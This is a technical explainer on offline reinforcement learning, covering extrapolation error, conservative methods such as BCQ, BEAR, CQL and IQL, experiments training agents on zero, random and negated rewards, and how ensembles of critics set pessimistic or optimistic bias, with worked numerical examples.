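1. A generative model proposes several actions similar to those in the data for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most a fixed amount, Φ.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

BCQ imitates the data when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when it has many proposals and a large Φ. In all the tasks, BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data, and its values stayed stable. When trained on 100,000 steps by an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, it clearly outperformed that expert. On expert data, increasing Φ made the values less stable and the performance worse. This is good evidence for the explanation, since Φ controls how far the agent can depart from the recorded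 actions.

The restriction was not always enough. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that the existing offline algorithms also failed to outperform the behaviour policy when trained on data from a single such policy.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same failure in SAC. When they trained SAC on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it earned negative returns, but its value estimates were large and positive. Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, adds that increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 steps did not help. More examples of the expert's actions provide no information about the actions the expert avoided.

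Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ stays too close to the data. In one of their examples, the recorded policy moves away from the goal 90% of the time. An agent that copies these frequencies will rarely reach the goal. But the data include both actions, so the agent could safely learn to choose the right one every time. Their algorithm, BEAR, therefore allows any action that occurs reasonably often in similar states. It compares a few actions from the actor with a few from a model of the data and limits the statistical distance between them. With such small samples, the distance mostly reflects whether the actor's actions occur in the data at all.

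The tests of BEAR used datasets of a million steps each, collected by random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. With data from partly trained policies, BEAR consistently beat both BCQ and TD3, which had no restriction on its actions. BCQ did well on near-optimal data but poorly on random data. TD3 often learned well from random data and failed on near-optimal data, although the latter contains much better examples. TD3's results are hard to explain by poor data alone, but they fit extrapolation error, because a random policy tries a wider range of actions than an expert does.

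BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs. Later methods such as conservative Q-learning change the critic's estimates instead of restricting the actor.

### One wrong value and no error in the data

The bus engine example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows how an error in the value estimate for a decision missing from the data spreads to the estimates for decisions in the data. The example uses the best policy, which is to keep low-mileage engines and replace high-mileage ones. The data include every decision except replacing a high-mileage engine. The survey sets the estimate for that decision 10 too high, then solves for the other three estimates so that each matches its target.

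| Mileage | Decision | In the data | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low | Replace | yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High | Keep | yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High | Replace | no | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

The Bellman error is zero for all three recorded decisions, but their values are wrong by 7.36 to 9.00. Keeping a high-mileage engine leads one period later to the missing decision, whose value is off by 10, so its own value error is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Keeping a low-mileage engine leads to the missing decision half the time and back to low mileage otherwise, so its value error e satisfies e = 0.9 × (0.5e + 0.5 × 10), which gives 8.18. Replacing a low-mileage engine leads back to low mileage, so its value error is 0.9 × 8.18 = 7.36.

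These large errors do not change any decisions, because the missing action is the best one at high mileage and overestimating it only makes it look better. But if a Q-learning agent trained on these data underestimated that action by more than 2.31, it would keep every engine forever, and the value of a high-mileage engine would fall from 4.31 to 2.00.

Overestimation becomes the dangerous error if the data lack the worse action, as they would if the managers had always replaced high-mileage engines. Underestimating the value of keeping these engines would then do no harm, but overestimating it by more than 0.23 would make the agent keep them. The effect of an error on a missing action thus depends on how good that action really is, which cannot be learned from the data.

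A single real replacement would reveal the error in the table, because its target would be −0.5 + 0.9 × 13.53 = 11.67, which is 2.64 below the estimate. An agent that could act would make that replacement the first time an engine reached high mileage, since replacing has the highest estimate there. If the estimate were instead 3 too low, the agent would keep the engine and would learn what replacing is worth only by exploring.

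## How deliberate pessimism makes agents prefer the familiar

Offline agents cannot correct overestimates for actions missing from their data, so many offline algorithms lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions on purpose. This bias acts much like an extra reward for staying close to past behaviour. It can be so strong that an agent behaves well even when trained on a reward that is zero everywhere or the opposite of the intended one.

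### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL adds a term to the critic's usual loss, the squared gap between estimates and targets:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the data's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

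Here α is the strength of the pessimism, not a step size. Minimizing the first average pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours. The second average has a minus sign, so it pushes up the values of actions in the data. The two pushes cancel for an action that is as common under the policy as it is in the data.

The version that Kumar and colleagues tested most replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the highest estimate in the state. Most of the downward push then falls on the action with the highest estimate. In the corridor dataset where every recorded move goes right, suppose again that the initial estimates from square 3 are 15 for moving left and 10 for moving right. Moving left gets 99% of the push, so its estimate falls even though that move never appears in the data. Once the estimate reaches 5, moving left gets less than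 1% of the push. The value of square 3 then depends on the recorded move, and the mistaken estimate of 15 no longer spreads to the other squares.

### A penalty that works like a reward

For the first version of the loss, setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate that each update aims for:

Q(s, a) = target − α [π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and π_data(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. If the policy takes an action 90% of the time in a state where that action makes up 5% of the data, the ratio is 18 and the penalty is 17α.

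| Share in the policy | Share in the data | Change to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | −899α |
| 90% | 5% | −17α |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 5% | 90% | +0.94α |

The penalty for each action stays fixed while the policy does, so the estimates converge to the policy's exact values for a different reward, r − α(π/π_data − 1). The designer created this implied reward on purpose. It is lower than r for actions that the agent takes more often than they appear in the data, and slightly higher for actions that it takes less often.

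Averaged over the policy's actions, CQL's reductions in estimated value outweigh its increases. If a state has two actions, and the policy takes one 90% of the time while the data contain it 5% of the time, CQL lowers that action's estimate by 17α and raises the other's by 0.89α. The average penalty is 0.9 × 17α − 0.1 × 0.89α = 15.2α. In general, the average is α Σ (π − π_data)²/π_data, which is zero only if the policy matches the data exactly. CQL therefore underestimates the policy's value on average, although it may overestimate individual actions that are common in the data. With limited data, the underestimate is guaranteed only if α is also large enough to outweigh sampling errors.

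Kumar and colleagues checked the guarantee on three datasets for the simulated hopper by subtracting the policy's actual return from its estimated value. The differences were −43, −11 and −7 for CQL, and +66, +1,399 and +4 for BEAR, which does not penalize values. A stricter form of CQL that omits the upward push on recorded actions gave −151, −23 and −157.

CQL improved performance most on data from mixed sources. On a hopper dataset that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert, while no other method tested scored above 11.1. On data from a single policy, it was about as good as the best earlier methods. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's scores on two other robots fell as the share of random data in such mixtures rose. A penalty that measures distance from all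 of the data, good and bad, would be expected to have this effect, though the smaller share of expert data could also have lowered the scores.

### How the data's habits enter the choice

The comparison with a reward is exact only for a fixed policy, because the penalty changes when the policy does. Kumar and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest estimated value under CQL maximizes return in the data minus α times the average penalty, summed over time.

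A single decision shows the effect. Suppose action A pays 10 and action B pays 4, after which the episode ends. If a share d of the data chooses A, and the policy chooses it with probability p, the policy's estimated value is

4 + 6p − α (p − d)²/[d(1 − d)]

When α is 1 and A makes up half of the actions in the data, the best p is 1, so the agent always takes the better action. If A makes up only 5% of them, the best p is 0.19, so the agent takes the worse action about four times out of five, even though every reward in the data is correct. It would always choose A only if α were 0.15 or less. An ordinary reward could not produce this mixture, because it would either make one action strictly better or leave the agent indifferent.

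More data of the same kind would not change the result, because the penalty depends on proportions. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the dataset grows, so a designer with more data can use a weaker penalty.

### Penalties from counts, and learning without a penalty

Count-based methods instead subtract something like β/√n from the target for an action, where n is the number of times the data contains that action in that state and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the single decision above has 100 records, five of them for A. The penalties are 0.45β for A and 0.10β for B, and the agent prefers B if β is above 17. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, β would have to exceed 174. This penalty measures uncertainty, so it fades as evidence accumulates. It also does not depend on the policy, so a given dataset produces a fixed change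 to the reward.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) has no explicit penalty. It never asks the critic about actions outside the data, so it does not need to lower their values. Its targets replace the highest estimate in the next state with an *expectile*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines as the number m that minimizes the average of

|κ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − m

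over recorded actions. The term 1(u < 0) is 1 for actions valued below m and 0 for the rest. With κ at 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary average, and as κ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value in the data. With κ at 0.9, and A and B equally common, the state is worth 9.4, close to A's 10. If A makes up only 5% of the data, the state is worth 5.9.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the weight as exp(η(Q − V)). A low η keeps the policy close to copying the data, and a high η moves it toward the best recorded action. If A makes up 5% of the recorded actions, the agent takes it 24% of the time when η is 0.3 and almost always when η is 3. The preference for common actions is adjustable here too, but it comes from averaging and imitation instead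 of a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists CQL and IQL among the major offline algorithms.

### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

If pessimism acts as an extra reward, it should still guide the agent when the original reward is useless. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained agents on the altered data and scored them by the true reward.

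The study covered five algorithms and about 16,000 training runs. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are actor–critic methods with provable pessimism. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return instead of maximizing value. The 15 locomotion datasets came from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and included hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d (a two-legged robot). "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data come from many different policies.

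| Dataset | Score of the data | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
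| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | ATAC | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, ATAC scored higher with each wrong reward than with the true one, and about twice as high as the behavior in the data. Plain imitation scored 53.3, so copying cannot explain the result. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown separately found that another offline algorithm could learn well from zero or random rewards on D4RL locomotion data.

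Two choices by Li and colleagues helped the agents. The hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, and for the wrong-reward runs they removed the recorded steps in which it fell. The data then stop just before each fall, so a pessimistic agent treats falling as unfamiliar and avoids it. Li and colleagues also chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, using the true scores, which someone who had only the wrong reward could not do.

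Removing the falls also complicates the comparison between algorithms. With the true reward and the falls removed, CQL scored 2.1 on walker2d, while ATAC scored 86.4. The missing endings are therefore enough to explain CQL's scores of about 2 with zero and random rewards, so those scores don't show that it needs a correct reward. Li and colleagues suggest that the missing endings made CQL's training unstable.

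The same pattern appeared in 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. In a reaching task, ATAC succeeded 86% of the time with the true reward and 81% to 83% with the wrong ones, compared with 59% for imitation. In a drawer-opening task, however, it succeeded only 35% of the time with zero reward, compared with 88% for imitation. Here too, the way the recordings ended contained information about the task, because Li and colleagues marked success as a final state, which the agent could treat as lasting forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps.

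### Why ending a recording can reveal the task

The same paper illustrates the mechanism with a gridworld in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for other steps. In 100 of the dataset's 500 episodes, the agent follows the best path to the key and stays there. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops.

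Imitation copies the most common path and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. PEVI, a count-based pessimistic algorithm, earned the best possible return of 0.92 with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. With zero reward, it works like this:

1. PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives any state without recorded actions a value below the lowest possible return.
2. The recordings that touch lava stop there, so the lava state gets this very low value.
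3. The low value spreads back through the targets to the steps that lead to the lava.
4. The recordings that reach the key continue to the end, so those steps keep a value close to zero, and the agent follows them.

With the negated reward, touching the lava earns a reward of 1 and reaching the key earns a reward of −1. The agent still goes to the key, because the low value of the place where the data stop outweighs the reward for touching lava. Although the reward is wrong, the lengths of the recordings separate good behaviour from bad, which Li and colleagues call a *length bias* in the data.

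### The survival-instinct theorem

Li and colleagues use "survival instinct" to mean the tendency of pessimistic agents to stay, over the long run, in situations their data covers. The term doesn't refer to self-preservation as such. An agent that fell would still be surviving in this sense if its data included falls and what came after them.

Their theorem describes what such an agent optimizes. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data never contain action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

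maximize the return from the rewards in the data, on condition that the expected discounted sum of c is 0

In other words, the agent follows the rewards it was given, right or wrong, but only among policies that never leave the data. The proof runs as follows:

1. The data say nothing about rewards for unrecorded actions. A pessimistic algorithm therefore looks for a policy that does well under every reward function that matches the data and takes any value from −R to 1 elsewhere. R is larger for more pessimistic algorithms.
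2. One of these functions is r − λc, which charges the agent λ for every unrecorded action.
3. A policy that often leaves the data does badly under r − λc when λ is large, while a policy that stays within the data pays nothing.
4. The learned policy must therefore rarely leave the data, and must earn almost as much of the recorded reward as the best policy that never leaves.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, for example, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. A penalty of more than 100 for an unrecorded action therefore outweighs anything the agent could gain by taking it.

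This differs from imitation because a pessimistic agent looks ahead. In the gridworld, every step towards the lava is common in the data, so an imitator takes it. A pessimistic agent avoids it because it leads to a place the data don't cover.

Li and colleagues proved that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, including some that learn a model of the environment, are pessimistic enough in this sense. Their proof does not cover CQL or IQL, for which the evidence is experimental and less consistent. The theorem also does not account for the difficulty of finding the right policy, and its error vanishes only as the dataset grows.

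### Good results also need favourable data

Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the policies that stay there are good. Li and colleagues say such data have a *positive data bias*, which they measure by the worst true return among policies that solve the constrained problem for any of the wrong rewards. Data from an optimal policy have the strongest possible bias, because an agent can stay within them only by acting optimally. That explains why a negated reward did so little damage on the expert halfcheetah data.

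Data from worse policies can also qualify if failed episodes end early. The medium hopper data come from a single policy that often falls, so longer episodes have higher scores. To stay upright in a familiar way, the agent has to keep hopping forward.

The medium-replay hopper data contain more ways to stay upright, so the reward determines which one the agent learns. With the negated reward, the PSPI agent stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0, compared with 101.4 when trained on the true reward. The true reward includes 1 point per step for not falling, so 31 is about what a hopper would score by standing still. The agent seems to have behaved as the theorem predicts, avoiding falls because they were unfamiliar and standing still because the negated reward penalized moving forward.

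Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length is unrelated to how well the agent runs. The medium-expert data contain both mediocre and expert running, and staying within the data does not favour either. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 41.0, almost the same as the 40.7 of the medium data alone. The wrong reward apparently led it to choose the worse of two familiar behaviours.

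Missing data can also lead a pessimistic agent to a worse choice, even when every recorded reward is correct. Suppose a cautious operator stops recording in the corridor whenever the agent reaches square 3. The dataset then contains many complete walks to the left exit and none to the right one, so a pessimistic agent goes left for a reward of 4 instead of right for 10. The theorem does not rule this out, since it applies only when the data cover the best policy's states and actions. Even with that coverage, too much pessimism can make the agent favour a worse action, as in the decision where it took the better action only 19% of the time.

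Pessimism makes some mistakes hard to correct by changing the reward. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic agent can adopt racial or gender biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward would not easily remove them.

### Protection from a bad reward or an unrequested goal

These results may mean that pessimism protects against reward misspecification. An online agent may discover behaviour that the designer never imagined but that the reward favours. A pessimistic offline agent can exploit a misspecified reward only through behaviours in its data. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are favourable. They suggest that designers could rely on this robustness by collecting only good examples where failures are too harmful to record, as in medicine.

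Online agents do not have this protection. *SR-Reward* (2025) describes an agent that learned online to control halfcheetah from a reward inferred from expert demonstrations. It did clearly worse than an agent with the true reward. The paper attributes this to exploration, which took the agent to unfamiliar states where the learned reward could be wrong. The experiment did not test whether a pessimistic offline agent would have done better with the same reward.

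Li and colleagues tested more directly whether pessimism can keep an agent safe, using 16 simulated navigation tasks with safety limits. They deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and trained ATAC on the rest, without giving it the rules. Its violations stayed within the limit in 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized safety algorithm for each task. But in the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's violations were 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Removing unsafe steps from the data therefore does not reliably keep an agent safe.

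Staying within the training data also does not prepare an agent for disturbances that push it outside that data. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) compared how legged robots trained offline and online performed when their actions were disturbed. Policies trained offline were more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to a lack of experience.

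The other reading is that pessimism gives the agent a goal that nobody specified. Under a zero reward, every policy is equally good, yet ATAC's hopper stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps on the medium data. Its behavioural objective came from the data and the algorithm. Someone inferring the reward from this behaviour might conclude that the designer had rewarded hopping.

Both readings describe the same mechanism, and which one applies depends on what the designer wanted from the data. A designer who selects recordings as examples of acceptable behaviour is in effect using them to specify part of the goal, but if the designer uses old logs only because they are available, the agent's preference for the habits recorded in them is an error. In the experiments the preference was often useful, but the researchers had prepared data in which unfamiliarity coincided with failure.

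If the second reading is right, the agent's apparent goal should also change when the designer keeps the reward the same but changes which episodes the data include or where they stop. The contrast between the medium and medium-replay hopper data fits this prediction, but the two datasets differ in other ways, so an experiment that changed only where episodes end would be a cleaner test.

### Testing algorithms with wrong rewards

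A high score on an offline benchmark does not show that an algorithm used the reward. ATAC's 84.8 on the medium hopper data looks like successful reward maximization until one sees that it scored 94.0 with no reward at all. Li and colleagues therefore propose that researchers also train each algorithm with zero, random and negated rewards. They combine the results into an estimate of how favourable the dataset is:

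best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return among the three wrong rewards)

If 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give 100/(100 − 91.5) = 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 100/(100 − 41.0) = 1.7 for the medium-expert halfcheetah data. A high number means that the algorithm could do well on the dataset without a useful reward, so the dataset is a poor test of whether the algorithm can maximize reward.

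The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. CQL's lowest score on the medium hopper data was 36.9, which gives an estimate of 1.6 instead of 11.8. The test also requires the true reward to score the resulting policies, so it is suited to simulated benchmarks and less useful to a designer who is unsure what the right reward is.

### Putting a floor under the pessimism

Very low estimates cause a different problem when an agent trains offline first and then continues to learn by acting. Suppose its best action is worth 10, but pessimistic training has lowered the estimate to 3. The agent tries a mediocre action, finds that it is worth 5, and switches to it because the estimate for the better action is still too low. As with other underestimates, the agent may take a long time to return to the better action.

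*Cal-QL* (2023) addresses this by calibrating CQL's estimates against a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. In the part of the loss that pushes values down, it replaces Q(s, a) with the larger of Q(s, a) and the reference policy's value in state s. Once an estimate falls below the reference value, lowering it further no longer reduces this part of the loss.

If the reference policy in the example is worth 7, the estimate for the best action stays at about 7 or higher instead of falling to 3, so the agent does not switch when it discovers an action worth 5. Unfamiliar actions with estimates above 7 still get the full penalty, which protects against optimistic errors. The size of the benefit depends on the data, however. If the reference policy were worth only 2, the floor would be too low to prevent the switch.

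## How ensembles of critics set the direction of the bias

Conservative Q-learning makes an agent pessimistic by adding a penalty. An agent with several critics, together called a *critic ensemble*, can get the same effect by using the lowest of their estimates. Using a high estimate instead makes the agent optimistic, and the number of critics affects how strong the bias is.

### Two critics and the lower of their estimates

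DDPG has no explicit maximum in its target, because an actor chooses the next action. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it tends to overestimate anyway. They compared two equally small updates to the same actor, one guided by the critic and the other by the true values:

1. The critic rates the first actor at least as highly as the second, because the first update follows the critic's estimates uphill.
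2. The second actor is truly at least as good as the first, because its update follows the true values uphill.
3. If the critic does not underestimate the second actor on average, its estimate for the first actor is at least as high as that actor's true value.

For example, the first actor might be worth 9.8 and have an estimate of 10.5, while the second is worth 10 and has an estimate of 10. Training keeps the first actor, whose estimate is 0.7 too high.

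Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, for a million steps. DDPG's average value estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes. An actor–critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much, because the actor changes so slowly that the current network and its older copy stay nearly identical. A version of Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the bias but did not remove it.

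Their own algorithm, TD3, uses a *clipped double estimate*. One update goes like this:

1. The agent draws a stored step from s to s′ with reward r.
2. A slowly changing copy of the actor proposes an action in s′, and the algorithm adds a little random noise to get a′.
3. Slowly changing copies of both critics estimate the value of a′.
4. Both critics move towards the same target, r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).
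5. After every second critic update, the actor moves in the direction that raises Q₁.

If the two critics' estimates are 12 and 9, r is 0 and γ is 0.9, the target is 8.1, whereas the first critic alone would have given 10.8. Taking the minimum greatly reduced overestimation on both robots. It can make estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues considered that far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids undervalued actions and so does not spread their values.

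They also measured what the minimum contributes to performance. The table gives average returns after a million steps.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Actor–critic Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum over the critics' estimates cut the four-legged Ant's return by 80% but slightly raised HalfCheetah's. HalfCheetah scored best with the Double DQN version, so the benefit of removing optimism depends on the task.

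### How the number of critics sets the sign

*Maxmin Q-learning*, from Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extends the idea to N critics and a list of actions. It takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action, then uses the highest of these minimums in the target:

r + γ maxₐ′ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The minimum over critics lowers the target, and the maximum over actions raises it. Lan and colleagues calculated the balance for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Before discounting, the average bias is

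ε(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × n/(n + 1/N)

With a single critic, t is 1/(n + 1) and the formula becomes Thrun and Schwartz's ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The table gives the bias when ε is 1.

| Critics | 1 action | 2 actions | 5 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.33 | +0.67 | +0.90 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.26 | +0.61 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.29 | 0.00 | +0.35 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.42 | −0.18 | +0.15 |

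With five actions, three critics remove the bias almost exactly, and adding a fourth makes the agent pessimistic. But the same three critics underestimate values when there are two good actions and overestimate them when there are twenty. An agent can therefore be pessimistic in some states and optimistic in others, with the same ensemble and the same reward.

These numbers don't apply directly to TD3, because its actor learns from the first critic alone and TD3 takes the minimum afterwards. If the actor always found the action that the first critic rates highest, the lower of the two estimates would be too low by 2ε/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] on average. With five actions that is 0.05ε too low, compared with 0.26ε too high for Maxmin Q-learning with two critics. The actor doesn't use the second critic's estimates to choose the action, so the choice doesn't inflate them. This calculation assumes that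 the critics' errors are independent, which is doubtful in TD3 because both critics learn from the same targets.

### When optimism helps

Lan and colleagues tested both positive and negative bias on a variant of Sutton and Barto's problem, where going right earns nothing and going left leads to the noisy state B. In their variant, B had eight actions, with random rewards within 1 of their mean. The mean was 0.1 in one version of the task, so going left was correct, and −0.1 in the other. They averaged the results over 5,000 runs.

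When B was good, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest. Double Q-learning underestimated B so much that it settled on a worse policy, while Maxmin Q-learning made progress with every ensemble size tested, from two to eight. When B was bad, all the methods learned to avoid it. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin Q-learning with the larger ensembles. The better bias depends on what the noisy regions contain, because optimism draws an agent towards them and pessimism keeps it away.

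The same dependence appears in more complex tasks. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a single setting to shift the target between pessimistic and optimistic estimates. On simulated control tasks, overestimation helped in some environments and underestimation in others. A designer therefore has to tune the bias for each task, or know in advance whether uncertain regions are likely to be good.

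### Controlling bias and noise separately

Adding critics to Maxmin Q-learning makes its estimates less noisy but also more pessimistic. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces REDQ, a method that separates the two effects. REDQ usually has ten critics. For each update, it picks two at random, uses the lower of their estimates in the target, and moves all ten critics towards that target. The actor learns from the average of all ten critics' estimates.

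Chen and colleagues proved that, in a version that stores values in tables, the target's average bias depends on the number of critics picked (two here), not on the size of the ensemble. Adding critics to the ensemble makes its average steadier without making the target more pessimistic.

REDQ performs 20 updates for every step of experience, while SAC normally performs one. When SAC also performed 20, it did badly on the two hardest robots, Ant and Humanoid. To find out why, Chen and colleagues ran each agent's current policy and compared the agent's value estimates with the returns that followed. They recorded the average and standard deviation of the error across the states and actions visited.

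With 20 updates per step, SAC's average error fluctuated, and its errors differed widely between states and actions. REDQ underestimated values slightly and by nearly the same amount everywhere, which leaves the ranking of actions largely unchanged. An ensemble that used the average of its critics in its targets, rather than a minimum, also had more even errors than SAC and did better on Ant and Humanoid. This suggests that the evenness of the bias matters as well as its sign, although averaging could have helped in other ways.

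### Hundreds of critics for offline learning

In offline learning, disagreement between critics can show where data are missing. Training pulls all the critics towards the same values for recorded actions, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses this disagreement in SAC-N, a version of SAC that has N critics instead of two and takes the minimum of all N in both the target and the actor's objective.

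If the critics' estimates for an action are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their minimum is below their mean by an average of 0.56σ with two critics, 1.54σ with ten and about 3.0σ with 500. Adding critics therefore increases the penalty on actions they disagree about. In an experiment with ten critics, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for actions from the data.

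Across 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, SAC-N scored 84.5 on average, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning, 49.9 for imitation and 16.2 for ordinary SAC. SAC-N also chose a wider range of actions than conservative Q-learning, since it can take actions that are not in the dataset if all its critics give them high values.

SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on some of the hopper datasets. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose estimates slope in the same direction. Suppose two critics estimate the value of a recorded torque as 10. If their slopes are 3 and 3.1, their estimates for a torque one unit higher are 13 and 13.1. The minimum is 13, so there is almost no penalty, even though neither critic was trained on data there. With slopes of 3 and −3, the estimates would be 13 and 7, and the minimum would be 7.

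Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that penalizes critics for having similar slopes at recorded actions. It scored 85.2 with fewer than 50 critics. It helped most on a small dataset of 5,000 steps in which people used a robot hand to align a pen, scoring 52.1 compared with 9.5 for SAC-N and 25.8 for imitation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N's large ensemble as a drawback and EDAC as the response to it.

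### A preference for or against disagreement

The minimum of two estimates equals their average minus half the gap between them. It is thus a special case of a more general rule:

average + β × spread

For two critics, the standard deviation of their estimates is half the gap between them, so β = −1 gives the minimum. β = 0 gives the average, and a positive β gives an upper bound, which is higher when the critics disagree more.

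Suppose two critics value action A at 12 and 8, and both value action B at 9.5. The averages are 10 and 9.5, so an agent that uses the average takes A. An agent that uses the minimum compares 8 with 9.5 and takes B. With β = 1, the estimates are 12 and 9.5, so A leads by 2.5 rather than the 0.5 it leads by on average.

If the agent takes A in the next state, the minimum also lowers the target for the step before it, by 2γ, or 1.8 when γ is 0.9. This acts like a penalty of 1.8 for moving towards states where the critics disagree, and an upper bound with β = 1 acts like a bonus of the same size, though neither is part of the specified reward. During training, the bonus usually shrinks as the agent gathers data in those states, while the penalty can last because the agent avoids them.

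In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) call one result of taking the minimum of the critics *pessimistic underexploration*. If the minimum has a false peak at some action, the actor concentrates on that action and rarely tries the distant actions that could show the peak is false. They found evidence of this in Ant. SAC and TD3 also add noise equally on both sides of the preferred action, which is wasteful because recent policies have usually covered one side already.

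Optimistic Actor-Critic uses both kinds of preference:

1. It trains the critics and the main policy with pessimistic estimates, as SAC does.
2. In each new state, it shifts the main policy towards actions with a higher upper bound.
3. It limits the shift, so that the exploring policy stays close to the main one.
4. It acts with the shifted policy and stores the experience for training.

The upper bound influences which experience the agent collects but is never used to compute a target, so the optimism cannot build up through bootstrapping. On Humanoid, the algorithm needed less experience to learn than any earlier method.

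*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) presents Bootstrapped DQN, which explores through disagreement among several value functions, without calculating a bound. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes these value functions as separate outputs, or heads, of one network. Each head has different starting weights and its own target network, and may learn from a different part of the stored experience. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends.

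This matters when an agent must make several unlikely moves in a row. The corridor agent that undervalued the right exit reached it directly on about one in 400 visits to square 2. If one of ten heads still valued that exit correctly, the agent would follow that head in a tenth of episodes and walk straight to the exit. Osband and colleagues report faster learning and higher total reward on most Atari games.

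### Errors that all the critics share

Both kinds of preference depend on disagreement between critics as a measure of error, but critics can agree on a wrong value. Suppose each critic's estimate is the true value plus an error shared by all the critics and an error of its own. The spread of the estimates reflects only the individual errors. If five equally good actions have errors that are identical across critics, the average overestimate is 0.67ε whether there are three critics or 500. *CARE-VI* (2026), which uses the gap between two critics to judge their reliability, states that the gap cannot reveal an error both critics share.

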